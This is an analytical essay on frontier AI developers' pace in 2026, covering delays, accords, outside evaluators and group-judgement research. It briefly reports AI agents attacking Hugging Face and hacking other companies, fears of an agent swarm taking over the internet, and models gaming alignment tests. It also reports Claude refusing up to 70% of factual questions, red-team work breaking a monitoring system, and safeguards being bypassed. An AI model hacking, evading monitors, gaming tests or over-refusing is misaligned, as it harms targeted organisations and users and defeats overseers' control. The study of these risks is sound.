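OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. According to a Reuters timeline published by the Cyprus Mail, the company admitted at the press conference that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor the systems it was building, and moments later its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI had paused work on Astra and stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

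On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published his call to slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

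Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. Altman promised to let in evaluators too, and Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Keeping capabilities from the public would not stop a company from using AI to speed up its own research. Zuckerberg openly disagreed with Amodei because he thought each company should set its own pace and that the threat of liability gave it a strong reason to prevent harm.

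Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. This did not strictly contradict Amodei, who had written that progress would still seem fast. But endorsing the essay had not yet required anyone to give anything up, and Aumann's argument implies that a company that meant to race would have endorsed it too.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* says they promised controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors to oversee it all. None of these promises limits how fast the companies may develop AI. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's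 executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies.

### What had followed by December

Amodei announced the first measurable delay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA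 de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were to follow.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before he announced any of this. Google, whose AI chief had praised the September essay, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

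Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But the blog also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than anything the four executives said in September.

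Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, Anthropic might need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits would total 84 days under Anthropic's promise, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's proposal.

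In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The law he proposes might add about a year, whereas Anthropic's own rule adds less than three months. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited. If competition were holding Anthropic back, one would expect this gap between the delay Amodei thinks is needed and the delay his company imposes alone.

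### Investors, courts, China and the White House

Investors are one source of that pressure. Reuters attributes the pace of releases partly to Anthropic's and OpenAI's wish to go public. Altman put off OpenAI's offering, telling Fortune it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as quoted in Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would also expect a return.

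Investors may care less about short delays than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced a delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may also have raised the price. Google has been a public company since 2004, so an upcoming offering cannot explain its four releases. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that a race for customers and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The leader has the least to lose if all the companies slow down together.

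American competition law discourages a joint slowdown. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as a plain restriction of output, in which case a safety argument would probably not make it legal. But David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition.

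AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said the idea "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies want to keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that each company remains free to slow development of its own models. Fear of antitrust suits can therefore explain why the companies have no joint agreement, but not why OpenAI launched Astra when it did.

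Competition with China is a stronger argument against long delays than short ones. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of six weeks or 84 days fits easily within that. Delays that add up to a year or more might not, unless Chinese developers also slowed down, perhaps because they had fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei wants to protect the lead with chip restrictions and stronger defences against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That makes Chinese cooperation harder to get. China's Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

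Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only help China. He did not order any of these companies to release a model. His government probably had a larger effect by withholding a rule that would let them slow down together without breaking the law or having to trust one another. By early September it had introduced only a voluntary security review of models before release, which began in August, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI*.

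### Same pressures, different beliefs

The American companies faced the same courts, president and Chinese rivals, so the differences in what they did are a rough test of whether beliefs matter. Anthropic, which talks most about catastrophe, delayed its next model, although it says no incident forced it to. OpenAI paused training after its own agents attacked another company. Google kept releasing models, even though Hassabis's views are close to Amodei's. Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory but cannot necessarily decide what the company does, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord. Zuckerberg, who worries least about extinction, was the one who rejected coordination.

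This pattern suggests that beliefs have some effect, but Anthropic also had the least to lose by waiting, since it was ahead and might have stayed ahead after a six-week delay. Separating the effect of beliefs from that of competitive position would require a worried company that was behind or an unworried one that was ahead. The effect was also small. These executives' beliefs range from a 25% chance of disaster to near-indifference, yet none of their companies stopped building, and the visible difference in pace was a few weeks or months.

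Competition does not explain everything else. Amodei gives three reasons for thinking a pause undesirable, and only the first concerns rivals. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, and suspects that he would not. If thezvi is right, Anthropic would go on building even without rivals, because Amodei, its chief executive, shares the belief in unprecedented benefits that Schmidt attributed to the whole industry. Employees who think the benefits can wait might support such a pause, and for them competition would be the main obstacle to pausing.

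Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is in some tension with the February policy, which held that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. thezvi also finds no explanation of how the company would discover it was wrong.

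## What helps a like-minded group decide better, and do the companies do it?

A company that says it would stop if it were wrong needs a way to find out whether it is. Psychologists have tested several ways to improve a group's judgement, and each addresses a different problem. A secret ballot, for example, helps people who are afraid to disagree with their boss, but it doesn't bring new views to a group whose members have all read the same forums.

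### Estimates before discussion

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to stop senior or talkative experts from swaying everyone else. A coordinator asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and invites them to revise their estimates. After a few rounds, the average or median of the final answers becomes the group's estimate.

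In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi groups. These groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They also beat an average of people's separate estimates in 12 of 16 studies. Many of the participants were students answering questions with known answers, so the results may not apply to a decision on releasing an AI model.

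Seeing other people's answers does not always help a group. In a 2011 experiment in Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts about Switzerland. When students saw the others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their groups became no more accurate. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learn their colleagues' preferences early pay less attention to facts that come up afterwards. A company would therefore do best to circulate the evidence first, collect private estimates, and only then let anyone say whether they want to release the model.

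No frontier developer appears to have published a release decision made this way. Anthropic's staff surveys come closest, but neither February's survey of 16 people nor October's emoji polls kept the answers private. An anonymous form would have taken almost no effort, though it would not have helped with assumptions that nearly all the staff share.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Janis advised leaders to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who heard from someone who actually held a minority view with people who heard from someone playing the part. The real dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate happened to believe the position they were arguing. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think up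 more support for their original opinion, perhaps because they felt they had now dealt with the other side.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found much the same in 2002 with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members disagreed from the start were less likely to look only for evidence that supported their favourite option, and a devil's advocate helped less than real disagreement did. In 2006 they gave 135 groups a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups that began by disagreeing found the best candidate significantly more often than groups that began by agreeing on the wrong one, which hardly ever found the best. This was true even if nobody had favoured the best candidate at the start.

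So dissenters can improve a group's decisions even when they are wrong. On this evidence, LeCun might have improved Meta's decisions by staying, even though he was wrong about what language models could do.

Since 2024, Anthropic has had an alignment stress-testing team, founded by Evan Hubinger, that looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. This is better than asking someone to play the critic for an afternoon, because the team does this work all year and Hubinger is sincerely worried. But he also thinks Anthropic is trying its best, so the team may not dissent much on whether to build the next model.

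Competitors have a stronger motive to find fault. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models too willing to help with misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy.

The easiest source of real dissent is the staff a company already has. Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their employees will conclude that they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. If so, employees' objections can work even when the objectors have no formal power. OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers, whatever the reason, probably discouraged others from objecting.

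### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more structured kind of disagreement called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 AI experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They debated and looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers ought to change somebody's mind.

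In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side had moved substantially towards the other. The researchers calculated that resolving even one of the best cruxes (questions whose answers could change the forecasts) could be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

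The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer deadline. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might cause serious harm.

Talking to sceptics may still be useful, because the researchers recruited people who disagreed strongly, and such people are probably the hardest to move. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the exercise as a study of the method's limits. But the exercise did rule out the explanation that the two sides disagreed only because they had never listened to each other. If two months of discussion cannot bring the two sides together, hiring a few sceptics is unlikely to change the average p(doom) at Anthropic.

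The search for cruxes may be more useful to companies than the debate. After seeing the data, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. They could have agreed beforehand on which measurements would count as a doubling, and on what Anthropic would do if the result was too close to call. No frontier developer appears to have announced an adversarial collaboration on one of its own decisions.

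### Outsiders in the office

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

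Anthropic then gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
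|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Approved employees, whom OpenAI selects |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice and, usually, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
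| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, but OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Answering back | METR can publicly object to redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports some of Anthropic's terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports some of Apollo's.

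OpenAI's other agreements are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broad survey. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot tell the public what it learns about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

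Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also said that interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

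Assessors' lack of access to Slack matters particularly for groupthink, because training records can show what a model did but not whether engineers thought a test was worthless and gave up saying so. An assessor who meets only approved employees may form the same illusion of unanimity that Janis thought insiders had.

### Independent employment and independent views

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. It relies on donations, so no AI company can threaten its income. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

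A company can still refuse to let METR in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, openly describes how this affects METR's work. METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but it made these small concessions because it needs the companies to let it in again, and that pressure exists whether or not it shares their beliefs.

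Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners can lose their independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors, worked towards consensus and deferred to the banks. One of them had seen colleagues begin to side with a bank within three weeks. This happened even though the examiners had legal powers and a public salary, and the banks had not chosen them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors.

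The assessors also come largely from the community they assess. METR is in Berkeley, and some of its staff used to work at the companies. Goodfire is in San Francisco, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Apollo began in London, but it studies scheming by AI models, which the AI safety community worried about long before most other people did. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern misaligned models or ways to catch them, and none covers emotional dependence or discrimination, so they do little to change the industry's list of dangers.

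People from the same community can still correct one another. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the August threshold, and changed its own mind when the data surprised it. Using assessors who don't work for the company is a good remedy for the wishful thinking that comes with owning its shares, but it does little to correct an assumption that assessors and staff picked up in the same place. By the formula for correlated error, four assessors who share that assumption provide less information than four independent ones.

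The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it is in London and the British government pays for it. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the testers got the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented.

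The institute pays its staff independently of the AI companies, but its views are less separate from theirs. Its senior staff have included Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI. METR lists it as a partner. It also answers to ministers, who have their own opinions. When they changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias. Assessors who had spent their careers in aviation, nuclear power or mental health would probably think less like AI developers than British AI researchers do.

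### What outside views cost

Those assessors would also know less about AI, at least at first. How much this matters depends on the task. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. An outsider with a well-defined target can evidently be useful within a month. Judging overall risk takes longer, and the outsider has to rely more on insiders' explanations.

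Reviews also take time, and the companies may not wait for them. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 5 November, and Anthropic released newer models four days later. A company that waits for such a review may lose months to its rivals, but if it goes ahead, the review can only affect later decisions. Assessors who already work in the company's offices should be quicker, because they know the systems before a new model arrives.

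Evaluators work for several rival companies, so they could also leak secrets from one to another, even by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with codenames for unreleased models. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

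Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both rules would make leaks less likely. The first would also discourage staff from speaking frankly. The second would make it harder for evaluators to notice that two companies had made the same mistake, which is one of the best reasons for evaluators to visit both.

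### Protection for people who speak up

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. The briefings counter mindguards, people who shield a group's leaders from dissent, because a middle manager can no longer keep a report from the officers and directors.

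The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, might not have qualified. A general fear that AI will kill everyone also does not count as a specific danger, and the law does not clearly protect people who talk to journalists or to nonprofits such as METR. European law is broader. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act. They also cover contractors and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

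Research on corporate fraud suggests that money, as well as protection, affects whether employees report wrongdoing. In a 2010 study of 216 large American cases, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers. SB 53 offers no such reward, and an early employee of an AI company may have shares worth millions to lose.

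### Who can stop a release?

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company, and the trust can choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI has a safety and security committee that can halt a release. Its chair when OpenAI restructured in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, who works far from the company's offices and is not on its staff. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so directors who opposed him could not prevail for long.

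Neither the trust nor the committee is publicly known to have stopped a model. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever done so. The committee may have forced changes in private or been satisfied every time. Legal authority alone is also not enough, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman and almost all the staff sided with him.

Evidence from other industries gives only modest hope that independent directors improve decisions. In 2002 Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found no sign that American companies with more independent boards performed better. But they measured financial performance, and a safety committee that does its job may well reduce profits. Part-time directors also depend on executives for information, so they would be in a stronger position if assessors such as METR reported to them directly.

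Even people inside the safety community see a fairly clear need for someone with the power to say no. In 2024 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told Mint, in *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, that "if there are no hard constraints", a company in a race can easily talk itself into cutting its tests short.

### Evidence that strangers can check

Another way to get independent views is to publish enough evidence for people not chosen by any company to judge the risks themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. Without an agreed standard, the public has to trust experts' judgement, which is where shared assumptions can do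 the most damage. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment show how far practice is from publishing that much evidence.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for published research. Its eight principles include independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University in England, models the code on aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show that a specific failure is very unlikely, not just that average performance is good. The code also has four levels of disclosure, so a company could let a reviewer check a dangerous or commercially sensitive result without publishing all of it.

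In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%, the top of the 95% range that Navaie uses.

That result is weaker than it looks. A new paper usually can't cite a replication of its findings because other researchers haven't had time to do one, although it could cite an outside audit. Navaie did the coding alone, and the pilot has no comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers. A larger study, with a second coder, is under way.

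The code would help most when everyone accepts weak evidence because it fits their expectations. It has no force unless journals, funders or companies adopt it, and Navaie recognises that the first adopters will publish more slowly than everyone else.
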